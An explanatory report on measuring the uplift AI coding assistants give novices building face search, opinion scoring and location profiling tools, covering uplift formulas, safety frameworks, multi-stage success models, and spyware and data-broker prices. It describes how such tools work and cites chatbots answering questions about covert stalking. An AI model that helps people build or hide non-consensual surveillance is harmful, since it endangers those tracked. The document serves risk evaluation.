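# Measuring how much AI coding assistants help novices build surveillance tools

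## Coding assistants, surveillance tools and the meaning of uplift

A coding assistant is an AI system that writes, explains or repairs software from instructions in ordinary language. People who have never programmed for a living can use one to make working software, some of which could be harmful. Surveillance tools, for example, identify, track, score or profile people, and the concern is with those that do so without consent. Researchers can measure how much more a person can do with an assistant than without it, and they call this uplift. Most controlled studies of uplift have dealt with biological weapons and cyberattacks.

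A novice here means someone without professional programming experience. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling its most dangerous model capabilities, instead defines a novice in biology or chemistry as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", which leaves out most of the public.

### Assistants and agents

The simplest coding assistants answer in a chat window. The user describes a program, gets back some code, and then has to save it, install whatever it depends on, run it and work out what any error messages mean. A coding agent is a coding assistant that does these tasks itself, running commands and testing its work through many steps unaided. It writes a file, runs it, reads the error, changes the file and runs it again until the program works or the agent stops, and the user may never look at the code.

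The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" in February 2025 to describe programming with an AI assistant by accepting every change unread and pasting error messages back without comment. *Vibe coding* (Sarkar and Drosos, 2025) analysed five videos, about eight and a half hours in all, of developers thinking aloud as they worked this way. The developers repeatedly asked for something, skimmed the code or tried the program, and asked again, occasionally editing by hand. Their expertise still mattered, but they now used it to give the system the right background, judge its output quickly and decide when to step in themselves.

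This is limited evidence about novices, because none of the videos showed a person without programming experience and the tools in them date from early 2025. With a current agent, a novice can probably get a simple program running without writing any code, but still has no way to tell whether the program is any good. For example, a face search tool that gives a name for every photograph looks finished even if the names are wrong.

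### Three surveillance tools

Face search relies on a model that turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers. Two pictures of the same person should give more similar lists than pictures of two different people. The program stores a list for each known face, computes one for the new picture, and reports a match when the new list is close enough to a stored one. By repeating this comparison on images from several cameras, the program can track a person across them.

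Someone has to choose how similar two faces must be for a face recognition system to call them a match. A looser cut-off finds more true matches but also produces more false ones. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that the system wrongly calls a match. Even at a rate of one in 100,000, a search against a million stored faces returns about ten wrong people. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026), a study of how the chatbot responds to surveillance requests, recounts the mistaken arrest of a Black man in the United States after an incorrect match.

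Opinion or sentiment scoring sorts text into categories, such as favourable and hostile, or angry and calm. When a category is attached to a named account, it becomes a score for a person. Hussain describes reports that Iranian government agencies have used sentiment methods to estimate public attitudes, and that Russia's Oculus system monitors individuals who share restricted material. A coding assistant can help write the scoring program, and a language model can also do the scoring inside it. Earlier research found that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, could supply usable text classifiers from only a few examples.

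Location profiling starts with a series of timestamped positions. The place where a phone or car spends its nights is probably its owner's home, and the place where it spends weekdays is probably a workplace. The other positions show habits, such as visits to a clinic, a place of worship or a friend's flat. According to Hussain, China's Sharp Eyes programme combines cameras, licence-plate recognition and geographic information tools, so cameras alone can provide a record of where a car has been.

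Commercial spyware breaks into a target's device to read what is on it, so it depends on security flaws and ways to exploit them. Face search, opinion scoring and location profiling process photographs, posts and position records that the operator already holds or can collect, so they don't require hacking. A safety test that looks for skill at hacking would therefore detect help with spyware but could miss help with the other three.

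### Lawful uses of the same parts

Some everyday software uses the same components as surveillance tools, and sometimes the same code line for line. Examples include phone galleries that group pictures by the person in them, sentiment analysis of product reviews, and fleet software that works out where vans stop and for how long. A script that reports where a vehicle usually parks overnight works equally well on a delivery van and on a former partner's car. The two uses differ in whose data goes in, whether that person agreed, and what the operator does with the result, none of which need appear in the code.

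Engineers call technology with both harmless and harmful uses dual-use. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a paper on designing laboratory trials, treats an AI capability as neutral until someone's intentions and actions make it risky. A request for help with a dangerous pathogen at least names the pathogen, but someone who wants a face-matching program fixed may not mention anything suspicious.

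This is a problem for safeguards, the measures a provider takes to prevent, detect or stop misuse. A common safeguard is a classifier, a program that sorts requests, conversations or accounts into categories such as permitted and suspect. It can use only the information it receives. A provider may also have the rest of the conversation and the account's history, which can reveal more than the code. According to Hussain, for example, the operators whom OpenAI banned in 2025 for debugging a social media monitoring tool had also used ChatGPT to draft sales pitches for it. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, no provider sees any of this information.

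Test designers face the same ambiguity. SocialHarmBench, a set of 585 test requests on political and social harms, leaves out any request that could plausibly be innocent. This gives a clean test of whether a model refuses openly harmful work, but it drops the requests that a builder of surveillance tools could most easily pass off as routine. Hussain kept some of these requests, including one for a face recognition system spanning several cameras, so some of the help scored as harmful is help that a shop owner or a photographer might legitimately want.

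### What uplift measures

Suppose researchers give one group of people an assistant and another group none, set both the same task and score the results. Uplift is the average outcome with access minus the average outcome without it:

$$U = \bar{Y}_{\text{access}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{no access}}$$

If $Y$ is 1 for a person who ends up with a working tool and 0 for everyone else, $U$ is a difference in success rates. If 30 of 100 people succeed in the first group and 10 of 100 in the second, uplift is 20 percentage points. This difference is a poor measure of the assistant's effect if the first group was more skilled to begin with. A randomised trial addresses this problem by assigning people to groups by chance, so researchers can attribute a difference in results to the assigned condition, within the limits of statistical error. People who have access but don't use it still count in the first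 group's average.

Expressed as a ratio, the same result is three times as many successes. Ratios can mislead when success is rare, since going from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 also triples the rate but adds only 0.2 percentage points. Published trials report both kinds of figure. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, and its table lists ratios, such as 2.53 for Anthropic's Opus 4 model, alongside results from studies that tested differences in averages. Readers cannot rank these results without the underlying scores.

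Uplift is measured against a baseline, which is what the same person could do without the assistant, using the web, free software, hired help or bought products. Companies use different baselines. For novices in biology and chemistry, OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example in its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In trials, the comparison group usually has ordinary internet access, but *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that this is no longer a clean comparison because search engines now have AI built in. For surveillance, the baseline is likely to be well above zero, since face recognition software and location trackers were on the market long before coding agents.

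AI companies and researchers also disagree about the word itself. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects the usages:

- The research organisation RAND counts any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI.
- The UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the AI Security Institute, ties uplift studies to bad actors and harmful real-world tasks.
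- Anthropic has used the word mostly about CBRN weapons, without a methodological definition.
- OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison.
- In marketing statistics, "uplift modelling" means predicting which customers will respond to an intervention.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* prefers the neutral term "treatment effect" because "uplift" presupposes improvement. The objection is fair, but the formula already allows for the opposite, since $U$ is negative if an assistant leads novices into a dead end they would otherwise have avoided. Vagueness is a bigger practical problem. *Principles and Guidelines* asks that a claim state the population, the task, the kind of AI access, the comparison, the outcome and the period. "Coding agents give uplift for surveillance" specifies almost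 none of these. A claim that meets the standard might read: among adults who have never programmed, eight hours with a particular agent raised the share who built a working face search by 20 percentage points, with a stated margin of error, compared with eight hours of web search.

The choice of outcome also needs to be justified. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends deriving the meaning of uplift from an explicit model of the risk. For a stalker, the relevant outcome may be finding one person once. For an agency that monitors protesters, it is scoring thousands of accounts every day with few enough errors to be useful. A novice could achieve the first outcome without coming close to the second.

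Uplift also differs from the compliance rate, the share of test requests to which a model gives substantive help. A model could comply with every request and provide no uplift if the user could have downloaded the same tool. It could also provide considerable uplift while refusing most openly hostile requests, because much of the work of building a surveillance tool looks like ordinary programming.

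### Surveillance in frontier safety frameworks

Large AI companies publish frontier safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and the protections each capability triggers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not track surveillance as a risk in their frameworks, and Meta does not include it among the focus areas in its own. The table draws on the OpenAI and Anthropic documents already named, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

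| Company | Version | Areas covered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development |
| Google | 3.1, April 2026 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine learning research and misalignment |
| Meta | 2 | Chemical and biological; cybersecurity; loss of control |

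OpenAI's row may change, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version of the rules was on the way. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing thresholds on September 1. OpenAI also lists five capabilities that it studies without fully tracking, such as long-range autonomy, but surveillance is not on that list either.

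The wider industry is similar. The evaluation group METR compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and its table of covered threats, two to five per company, does not include surveillance. The nearest entries are broad, such as "malicious use" at xAI and unlawful discrimination at scale at NVIDIA. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites unlawful surveillance as a prominent risk that receives less emphasis because frameworks focus on only some domains.

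Why biology and cyber? Google says it chose the domains where early research suggested that significant or severe risks were most likely to arise, and that it keeps looking for others. Anthropic confines its policy to the catastrophic risks it prioritises most and leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. (Its current version has no separate cyber threshold, although Anthropic includes offensive cyber operations among the priority risks in a proposal for regulating AI developers.)

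OpenAI is more explicit. It tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

1. There is a plausible causal path to severe harm.
2. Evaluators can measure the capability.
3. The harm is severe, which means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. The outcome is "net new": existing tools, such as those of 2021, could not produce it at that scale, at that cost or for that kind of actor.
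5. The harm is immediate, or no feasible remedy exists.

A novice with a working biological weapon could plausibly meet all five criteria. Surveillance fits them less well, mainly on severity. A man who uses face search to find a former partner may kill one person. A government that profiles a whole minority harms many more, but much of that harm is detention, fear and self-censorship, which a count of deaths, injuries and dollars captures poorly. The fourth criterion, novelty, is less clear-cut. States ran mass surveillance before 2021, so the outcome is not new for them, but it would be new for a novice who can now build what used to take a skilled team. An uplift trial tests whether novices can do that.

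A company can still regulate a risk that its framework leaves out. OpenAI says its other safety work covers many harms below the framework's severity bar. For example, *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved persuasion out of the framework and left it to rules on model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures act on what users do, but they do not require the company to find out, before release, how much a model adds to what users could already do. Such decisions can also change when legal requirements differ. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The areas it names include harmful manipulation, which is closely related to persuasion, as well as cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, but not surveillance.

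## Breaking the barrier into stages and choosing what to measure

Before measuring uplift, a researcher has to decide whose success to measure and at what task. A coding agent may greatly help a company bidding for a police contract but add little for a man who already knows his wife's phone passcode. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, define each scenario by its actor, target and vector (the type of attack). For cyberattacks alone, standard lists of each gave 560 combinations. They narrowed these down by asking which had happened before, which were plausible and where AI was likely to matter most.

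For surveillance, the equivalent questions are who builds the tool, whom it targets, what data it uses and what it is for. Data needs its own question because it accounts for much of the difficulty, and a coding assistant often can't help with it.

### Four kinds of builder

Programming is probably not the barrier for most jealous partners, who usually have one target and easy access to that person's data. *Supporting Socially Constrained Private Communications with SecureWhispers* (2025), a paper on messaging for people under this kind of surveillance, notes that such partners often share devices and accounts with the target. It also cites a survey of online retailers that found more than 2,000 devices usable for spying on a partner. *Towards On-Device Evidence Gathering for Intimate Partner Infiltration* (2025) assumes that the partner can unlock the phone but has little technical background,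 and so does only what the phone's ordinary menus allow. Some partners use stalking software or a phone-finding app, and according to *Security and Privacy Product Inclusion* (2024), some need no extra software.

An employer owns the network and the work accounts, so it already has the data. It may want to find out which of its staff are slacking or organising. ChatGPT wrote Hussain a working monitor that flagged union-related keywords in a company's network traffic and alerted management. A small firm with no programmer could gain a lot from that kind of help, unless it would otherwise have bought a monitoring product.

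Vendors build for clients, so they must collect data on strangers and make the product good enough to sell. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a commercial platform that sorted social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf by location, demographic group and political leaning. The platform was still at the pilot stage when Anthropic banned the account. IT Brew (2025) reported that OpenAI banned a user who wanted project plans and promotional material for a social media monitoring tool, supposedly for a government client. OpenAI said that users of this kind had not implemented any monitoring.

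A lone contractor working for a state has the most powerful client. In one of Anthropic's cases, a single consultant used Claude to do most of the engineering for a platform covering about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Access to the country's three mobile networks presumably came through the intelligence service that wanted the platform, since no coding assistant could have provided it. A consultant who takes on a national system is probably not a novice, so the case is better evidence that AI can replace a team than that it can replace training.

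### Six stages

Each of these builders has to obtain data, write the software, make it accurate enough to use, keep it running, hide it if necessary and act on the output. The table gives a rough judgement, based on the cases above, of how much a coding assistant could ease each stage, but nobody has measured these effects.

| Stage | Jealous partner | Employer | Small vendor | State contractor |
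|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining data | Little: often shares the phone | Little: owns the network | Some: collection scripts, but not permission | Little: the state provides access |
| Writing the software | Much, but ready-made tools may do | Much | Much | Much |
| Reaching useful accuracy | Little: can check one target by eye | Some | Some | Some |
| Running it continuously | Some | Some | Much | Some: the state provides servers |
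| Hiding it | Some | Often unnecessary | Some | Little: the state controls secrecy |
| Acting on the output | Little | Little | Little: the client acts | Little: the security services act |

Accuracy is rated only "some" because an assistant can write a test and swap in a better model, but it can't supply correctly labelled examples of the people the tool will be used on. An agent can help keep the tool running by repairing a collection script after a website changes, though someone still has to pay for the server and notice the fault. Acting on the output requires someone with some power over the target, such as a manager or a police officer.

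Hiding may need no code. In CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Emma Pickering of the charity Refuge says chatbots answered questions about how to stalk someone without their knowledge. A trial that scored only software would miss this help.

Murray and colleagues leave out of each calculation any step that the scenario can succeed without, and they avoid counting the same failure twice. For example, hiding is a required stage for a partner whose surveillance would end if discovered, but not for an employer whose staff know about the monitoring.

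### Multiplying the stages

If every stage is necessary, the chance of overall success is the product of each stage's chance of success given that all the earlier stages succeeded. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use this calculation for cyberattacks in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*.

Take three stages with invented numbers. A would-be builder gets data with probability $d = 0.3$, writes working software with probability $c = 0.1$ and keeps it in operation with probability $o = 0.5$:

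$$P = d \times c \times o = 0.3 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.015$$

So 1.5% succeed. Now suppose an assistant raises the coding probability to 0.9 and changes nothing else. Success rises to 13.5%. For a second group, with only a 0.02 chance of getting data, the same help has a much smaller effect in absolute terms:

| Chance of getting data | Success without help | Success with help | Ratio | Difference |
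|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5% | 13.5% | 9 | 12 percentage points |
| 0.02 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 9 | 0.8 percentage points |

Writing $c'$ for the coding probability with help, the two measures are:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{d\,c'\,o}{d\,c\,o} = \frac{c'}{c} \qquad\qquad \text{difference} = d\,o\,(c' - c)$$

Data access and operation cancel out of the ratio, so it is nine in both rows, but they shrink the difference. For every 10,000 people who try in each group, the help produces 1,200 extra working tools in the first and 80 in the second. Even perfect coding help could not raise the success rate above $d \times o$, which is 15% for the first group and 1% for the second.

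Researchers can't send novices out to collect strangers' movements, so they will usually hand out the data, which sets $d$ to 1. In this example, a trial that measured only coding would show a gain of 80 percentage points, but the same help would add 12 points or less outside the trial.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose the ratio as the main measure of uplift, partly because it has no units and so can be compared across tasks. They treat an infinite ratio, which occurs when people achieve nothing without AI, as a sign of a new capability that deserves the highest scrutiny. In a small trial, though, an infinite ratio can occur by chance, such as from one success in 50 with the assistant and none in 50 without it.

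Medical researchers settled on reporting both absolute and relative effects. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a reporting guideline for randomised trials, recommends this whenever the outcome is yes or no. Relative effects tend to vary less across groups with different baselines, according to *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, but they need to be reported with absolute effects when success is rare. Surveillance trials should also report both, along with an estimate of the stages they did not test.

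Neither figure accounts for how many people try. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm as attempts times probability of success times harm per success, and a trial measures only the probability of success. If an assistant made nobody more likely to succeed but led ten times as many people to try, expected harm would rise tenfold while measured uplift stayed at zero.

### What independent stages hide

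The product is exact if each probability is conditional on success at the earlier stages. It can be wrong if researchers measure each stage on a different group and multiply the averages, because this assumes that success at one stage is unrelated to success at the next. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their model neglects the correlation between stages.

In practice, the same people tend to be good at several stages. Suppose the 10% who can code are all among the 30% who can get data, and those are all among the 50% who can keep a tool running. Then 10% succeed without help, instead of 1.5%. If the assistant enables everyone who can get data to code, 30% succeed. The success rate rises by a factor of three instead of nine, and by 20 points instead of 12, even though the stage averages are the same.

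Help at one stage can also change who reaches the next. People who wrote their own program understand it well enough to repair it, but people who had an assistant write it may not. Suppose the first group's chance of getting data is still 0.3, and those who could code unaided still keep a tool running half the time, but those who needed the assistant do so only 20% of the time. Overall success with help is then 0.3 × (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2), or 6.3%, and the ratio is 4.2. A coding agent that also maintains the tool could instead raise the ratio.

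Then there are alternative routes. If a builder can either write the software or buy it, only one of the two has to work. With chances $p_1$ and $p_2$, and assuming the routes are independent, the stage succeeds with probability

$$1 - (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$$

If the builder has a 60% chance of finding a suitable product, the software stage succeeds 64% of the time without the assistant and 96% with it, so the ninefold ratio falls to 1.5. Accounting for existing products is probably the most important correction for surveillance, where so much is already on sale.

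Adding stages can also mislead. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* explains that people tend to give each stage a middling probability, so a long enough list pushes the total towards zero. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, uses the forecaster Nate Silver as his example. In August 2015, Silver described six stages between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination and put Trump's chances at 2%, but Trump won the nomination. Giving each of six surveillance stages a 50% chance likewise produces a total of 1.6%, regardless of the true probability.

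Splitting the barrier into stages is still useful because it shows where the difficulty lies and which stage a trial should test. Murray and colleagues find narrow steps easier to estimate, but warn that a detailed model leaves out routes an expert would have allowed for in a single overall guess. A sensible check is to have some participants attempt as much of the chain as is safe, and compare their success rate with the product of the separate success rates for those stages.

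### Choosing a measure

The simplest outcome to measure is completion, meaning whether the participant ends up with a working tool. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* accepts a yes-or-no result for a low-skilled lone actor, but argues that a good study should also record how AI changes what people do, such as how novices react to errors. Completion also misses the time AI saves people who would have succeeded without it, even if it cuts their work from a month to an afternoon.

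Completion time measures that saving, but people who never finish have no completion time, and averaging over only those who finish can make a helpful assistant appear to slow people down. Suppose 10 of 100 people finish without help, in five hours on average. With help, those 10 take three hours, and another 40 finish in eight. The average among finishers rises from five hours to seven, although nobody is worse off. Reporting the share of all participants who have finished by each hour avoids this problem.

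Measuring in money makes it possible to compare writing a tool, hiring someone to write it and buying one. In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani used the cost of tracking a person to argue about what American courts should count as a reasonable expectation of privacy. IAPP's *Tracking equipment keeps getting cheaper, study finds* reports that tracking a suspect with a GPS device was 28 times cheaper than having officers follow him. Officers could already follow people, so measuring only whether they could complete the task would have shown no change. Cost has often limited surveillance by states and companies.

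The number of people covered matters most for vendors and states, but it depends heavily on access to data. The Malian platform covers millions of SIM cards because it reaches all three mobile operators. If every trial participant gets the same files, the researchers can test whether a tool copes with a larger dataset, but not whether its builder could have obtained one.

Quality means how often the tool is right and how much it reveals about each person. It needs a pass mark, which depends on how the tool will be used. Ratios of quality scores are poor measures of improvement, since going from 2 to 4 on a ten-point scale rarely means that a tool is twice as good. This weakens the case for comparing ratios across different tasks.

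Anthropic divides uplift into speed, scale and depth. Speed corresponds to time, scale to the number of people covered, and depth probably most closely to quality, meaning how much an operation learns about each target. These categories suit existing operators. For example, Anthropic says a Chinese religious affairs intelligence unit that once had many teams of analysts now runs as a single office and produces thousands of investigations a month. But a novice who could build nothing before has no earlier speed or scale to compare with, so a novice trial still needs to measure completion.

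The main measure should depend on what the builder wants. For a vendor, it might be the cost per person covered at a stated accuracy. A researcher who records all five measures should still name the main one in advance, to avoid the temptation to report whichever changed most.

### The Harvard glasses

In 2024 two Harvard students, Nguyen and Ardayfio, built smart glasses that could identify strangers and look up their home addresses. *I-XRAY* (Nguyen and Ardayfio, 2024) lists the five existing technologies behind the project: camera glasses, a face search engine, a language model, a people-search site and a service that returned partial Social Security numbers. The students did not release their code.

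Existing services supplied nearly all the data. The students provided a picture of the stranger's face, and the services used it to find web pages, a name and an address. The students wrote the software that connected these steps. Henkel and Kremer's *Could Strangers Become a Thing of the Past* describes how the students' program detected faces in the glasses' video stream, sent them to face search engines and collected personal details from public databases.

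The system's accuracy came largely from the face search engine, which the students chose after testing how well such services worked. The Star's *Two students created face recognition glasses. It wasn't hard* (2024), a republished New York Times report, says that the system worked on about a third of the people they tried and took a minute and a half each time. The system was easy to hide because the glasses look ordinary, and one man the students identified at a station never noticed the recording light. Keeping the system running was the weak point, because the search company cut off the students' access for uploading photographs of people without consent.

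Nguyen and Ardayfio did the coding in four days, but they were not novices. Both were engineering students, and Henkel and Kremer mention a robotic tentacle and a finger-controlled electric skateboard among their earlier projects. Their time is therefore weak evidence of how long a beginner would need, with or without an assistant.

The project also shows how much the choice of measure matters. The language model picked out names from web pages as part of the finished tool, which is different from writing the tool's code. Nguyen and Ardayfio credit the model with making the whole process automatic, and say a discreet phone picture would have worked as well as the glasses. Someone could have identified one stranger by taking that picture and using the same websites by hand, so the students' code added little on a completion measure, though it may have greatly increased the number of strangers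 identified per hour.

A manufacturer could supply even the part that the students wrote. *Meta's smart glasses companion app ships a complete, dormant face-recognition pipeline* (Buchodi, 2026) reports that the app for Meta's glasses contained face recognition models, a database and a matching system. When the researcher triggered the code directly with a test photograph, the app sent a notification that it had recognised a person. The feature was not active on an ordinary account, and it searched an index on the phone, not the web. If Meta switched it on, a wearer could recognise people already in that index without programming, and a coding assistant's uplift for that task would drop to almost nothing.

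## Finding what a novice could buy or download without an assistant

A coding assistant adds little where a cheap product already does the job. Suppose a finished product costs $P$, getting the tool written without AI costs $M$, and writing it with an assistant costs $A$, counting the novice's own time. Without the assistant, the novice would take the cheaper of the first two options, so the assistant saves

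$$S = \min(P, M) - A$$

As a hypothetical example, a freelance programmer might need 40 hours at $30 an hour, so $M$ is $1,200, and an assistant might reduce the cost to $100. If a suitable product costs $30, $S$ is −$70 and the novice has no reason to build anything. If the seller refuses to sell to the novice, the freelancer is the only alternative to the assistant, and $S$ rises to $1,100. A baseline therefore has to record who can buy a product as well as what it costs.

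The product also has to do the same job as the tool the novice would build. For example, a website that searches for one face at a time can help someone identify a stranger, but it wouldn't help a shop that wants to check every customer against its own list.

### What governments pay for spyware

Leaks and court testimony have made some spyware prices public. Intellexa's *Predator Premium National System* (2021) is a leaked offer to a government agency from the group of companies behind Predator spyware. For €13.6 million, the agency could monitor 20 phones at once and infect 400 in total. Each target had to open a link, and the phones had to be inside the country with local SIM cards. The price included installation by Intellexa's staff, several weeks of training, 24-hour support and a one-year warranty. Another 100 infections cost €900,000, reaching foreign numbers cost €3.5 million, and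 a second year of maintenance cost a quarter of the contract price. SecurityWeek describes another leaked Intellexa proposal, which offered monitoring of 10 phones at once and 100 infections for €8 million.

NSO Group, the Israeli company that makes the Pegasus spyware, had to discuss its prices in court after WhatsApp sued it. The Times of Israel's *Israel's NSO ordered to pay Meta $168 million for using WhatsApp* reports an executive's testimony that, between 2018 and 2020, NSO charged European governments a standard price of $7 million to hack 15 devices at a time. Hacking phones abroad cost another $1 million or $2 million.

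Italian police pay far less. As of December 2022, they could rent spyware for €150 a day, whichever vendor they used, according to The Record's *How Italy became an unexpected spyware hub*. IrpiMedia, an Italian investigative outlet, estimated a total of roughly €11,000 per wiretapping operation by multiplying that rate by the average length, about 74 days. *Inside Italy's low-cost spyware economy*, published by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, mentions prices as low as a few dozen euros a day.

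| Offer | Price | Phones at once | Price per phone monitored at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellexa, 2021 | €13.6 million | 20 | €680,000 |
| Intellexa, second leaked offer | €8 million | 10 | €800,000 |
| NSO, 2018–2020 | $7 million | 15 | About $467,000 |
| Italian rental, 2022 | €150 a day | 1 | €54,750 for a full year |

These products differ in how they get into a phone. Pegasus can infect one without any action by its owner. With the cheap Italian tools, the target has to be tricked into installing something, and EDRi explains that the phone company helps make the trick believable when the authorities ask it to. Once installed, these tools can be as invasive as Pegasus, according to The Record.

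At either price, the buyer needs little skill. According to a WhatsApp filing quoted by The Record, Pegasus customers only have to enter the target's number and press a button to install the spyware. A government that buys spyware is paying for other people's expertise, so an assistant that supplied the same expertise could save it money without giving it any new capability.

However, a government could gain more secrecy by building its own tool, and a comparison of prices alone would miss this benefit. Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025) reports that Intellexa could remotely access its customers' Predator systems, even those on the customers' own premises. A 2021 report from Italy's legislature found that administrators at the vendor RCS could remotely open unencrypted data collected for prosecutors.

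### Who may buy, and through whom

Private individuals can't normally buy high-end spyware, because the vendors sell to governments and need export licences. One vendor, NSO, has also cut off ten government clients after reports of abuse, according to VSquare, an investigative outlet covering Central Europe.

Resellers and brokers can get around some of these limits. Graham, Roberts and Bansal (2025) count 561 entities in the market, across 46 countries, between 1992 and 2024 in *Mythical Beasts*, a project of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The total includes investors, suppliers and individuals as well as vendors. The researchers treat it as a sample because many company registries reveal little and resellers work in private.

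The latest edition of *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of middlemen. Brokers usually trade single components such as exploits (ways of using a security flaw), while resellers repackage whole products and often add training or support. In 2018, for example, Bangladesh acquired Israeli surveillance technology through resellers in Hungary and Thailand, despite its own ban on trade with Israel. In Mexico, ten intermediaries sold Pegasus to government buyers under contracts that hid both the product and NSO's name.

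Middlemen also raise the price. People with experience in the industry told Roberts and colleagues that each broker adds 10 to 15% to the price of an exploit. Three resales would therefore raise the price by 33 to 52%. Resellers also mark up finished products. MATIC added nearly $1.5 million when it sold Pegasus to Poland's anti-corruption bureau. Roberts and colleagues conclude that such markups make high-end tools too expensive for smaller states and agencies. A cheaper way to build tools could matter most to these governments, if they could also get the exploits.

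### Monitoring, location data and face recognition for firms and police

Police forces and companies can buy surveillance subscriptions for much less, and the price usually includes the data. For instance, social media monitoring services collect public posts and let customers search them by place, topic or account. In 2016, Denver's police paid about $30,000 for one called Geofeedia. Later that year, the American Civil Liberties Union published records about police use of it, and Facebook, Instagram and Twitter cut off its access to their data. Geofeedia's software still worked, but the company soon laid off about half its staff.

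Anyone can now download a free, trained sentiment classifier to score opinions for such a service, and general chatbots can sort a handful of posts without any programming. A company could use an assistant to connect the classifier to employee messages it already holds, but it would still have to collect strangers' posts, which the platforms can block.

Location data brokers collect phone locations from apps and advertising networks and resell them. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that Fog Data Science sold American police a searchable archive of phone movements from $7,500 a year. The records identified each phone by an advertising identifier instead of a name. An assistant could write a script to find the phone owners' homes from overnight stops, but the script would be useless without the location data, and the subscription already included a search tool.

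Brokers also sell lists of named people, and some do little to vet buyers. For a study published in 2023, researchers at Duke University bought records about American military personnel, including health and financial information, for as little as 12 cents each, and found that brokers checked buyers inconsistently. A private person with a plausible story may therefore be able to get some kinds of data that the sellers' terms would seem to rule out. Researchers estimating a baseline should check what sellers do in practice, although buying strangers' data would raise its own ethical problems.

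Face recognition contracts range from a few thousand dollars to millions. Clearview AI, whose database consists of photographs copied from the web, offered police annual licences for as little as $2,000 in 2020. In 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement signed a $3.75 million contract with the company. Clearview agreed in a 2022 legal settlement to stop selling access to the database to most private buyers in the United States. A small police force therefore has an inexpensive baseline for searching billions of faces, but a shop needs a different product as its baseline.

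### What a private person can get

Jealous partners have the cheapest options. Phone-finding features are free, and a tracking tag costs about $30. Stalking apps, which send a phone's messages and location to whoever installed them, typically cost tens of dollars a month. Installing one usually requires a few minutes with the target's phone but no programming. A homemade app would require the same access, and its maker would also have to keep it working. For this buyer, $P$ is so low that an assistant's coding help probably adds almost nothing, although its advice on following someone might add more.

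Identifying a stranger is also cheap. In 2022 The New York Times tested a $29.99-a-month face search site on a dozen of its journalists, and the site found photographs of all of them. People-search sites sell addresses for a few dollars more. A subscription is an unreliable baseline for heavy use, though, because the face search company cut off the students who built the Harvard glasses.

People who want to search their own pictures or camera footage can use free face recognition libraries. These come with trained models, so the user doesn't have to collect millions of face images first. Beginner tutorials include matching photographs and spotting faces in video as ordinary programming exercises. A patient novice could therefore have built a simple face matcher before coding assistants existed.

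It is much less clear how many would have managed it. A tutorial uses clean example pictures, and it can't diagnose a failed installation on the reader's computer or adapt the program to a different camera. It may also leave the reader with the default cut-off for a match, which could be wrong for a large collection of faces. Coding agents handle installation and adaptation well, so an assistant probably makes the most difference to a novice's chance of getting a program to run when the novice is using free libraries. Even then, some novices could buy a product instead. Certain home cameras already recognise familiar faces for a subscription of roughly $10 a month, but the recognition works only with the maker's own cameras and features.

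The other traditional route is to hire a freelance programmer through an online marketplace, where rates run from about ten dollars an hour to more than a hundred. A client can describe a face matcher as a photo organiser to a freelancer as easily as to an assistant. But an assistant is faster and more private than a freelancer, who may take days to deliver, knows about the project and may ask what it is for.

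### Rules that change the price or the buyer

When a rule takes a product off the market, an assistant can add more, even though the assistant itself is no better. The seller's refusal had the same effect in the invented example. Researchers should therefore record the date of the baseline and which sellers were still in business then.

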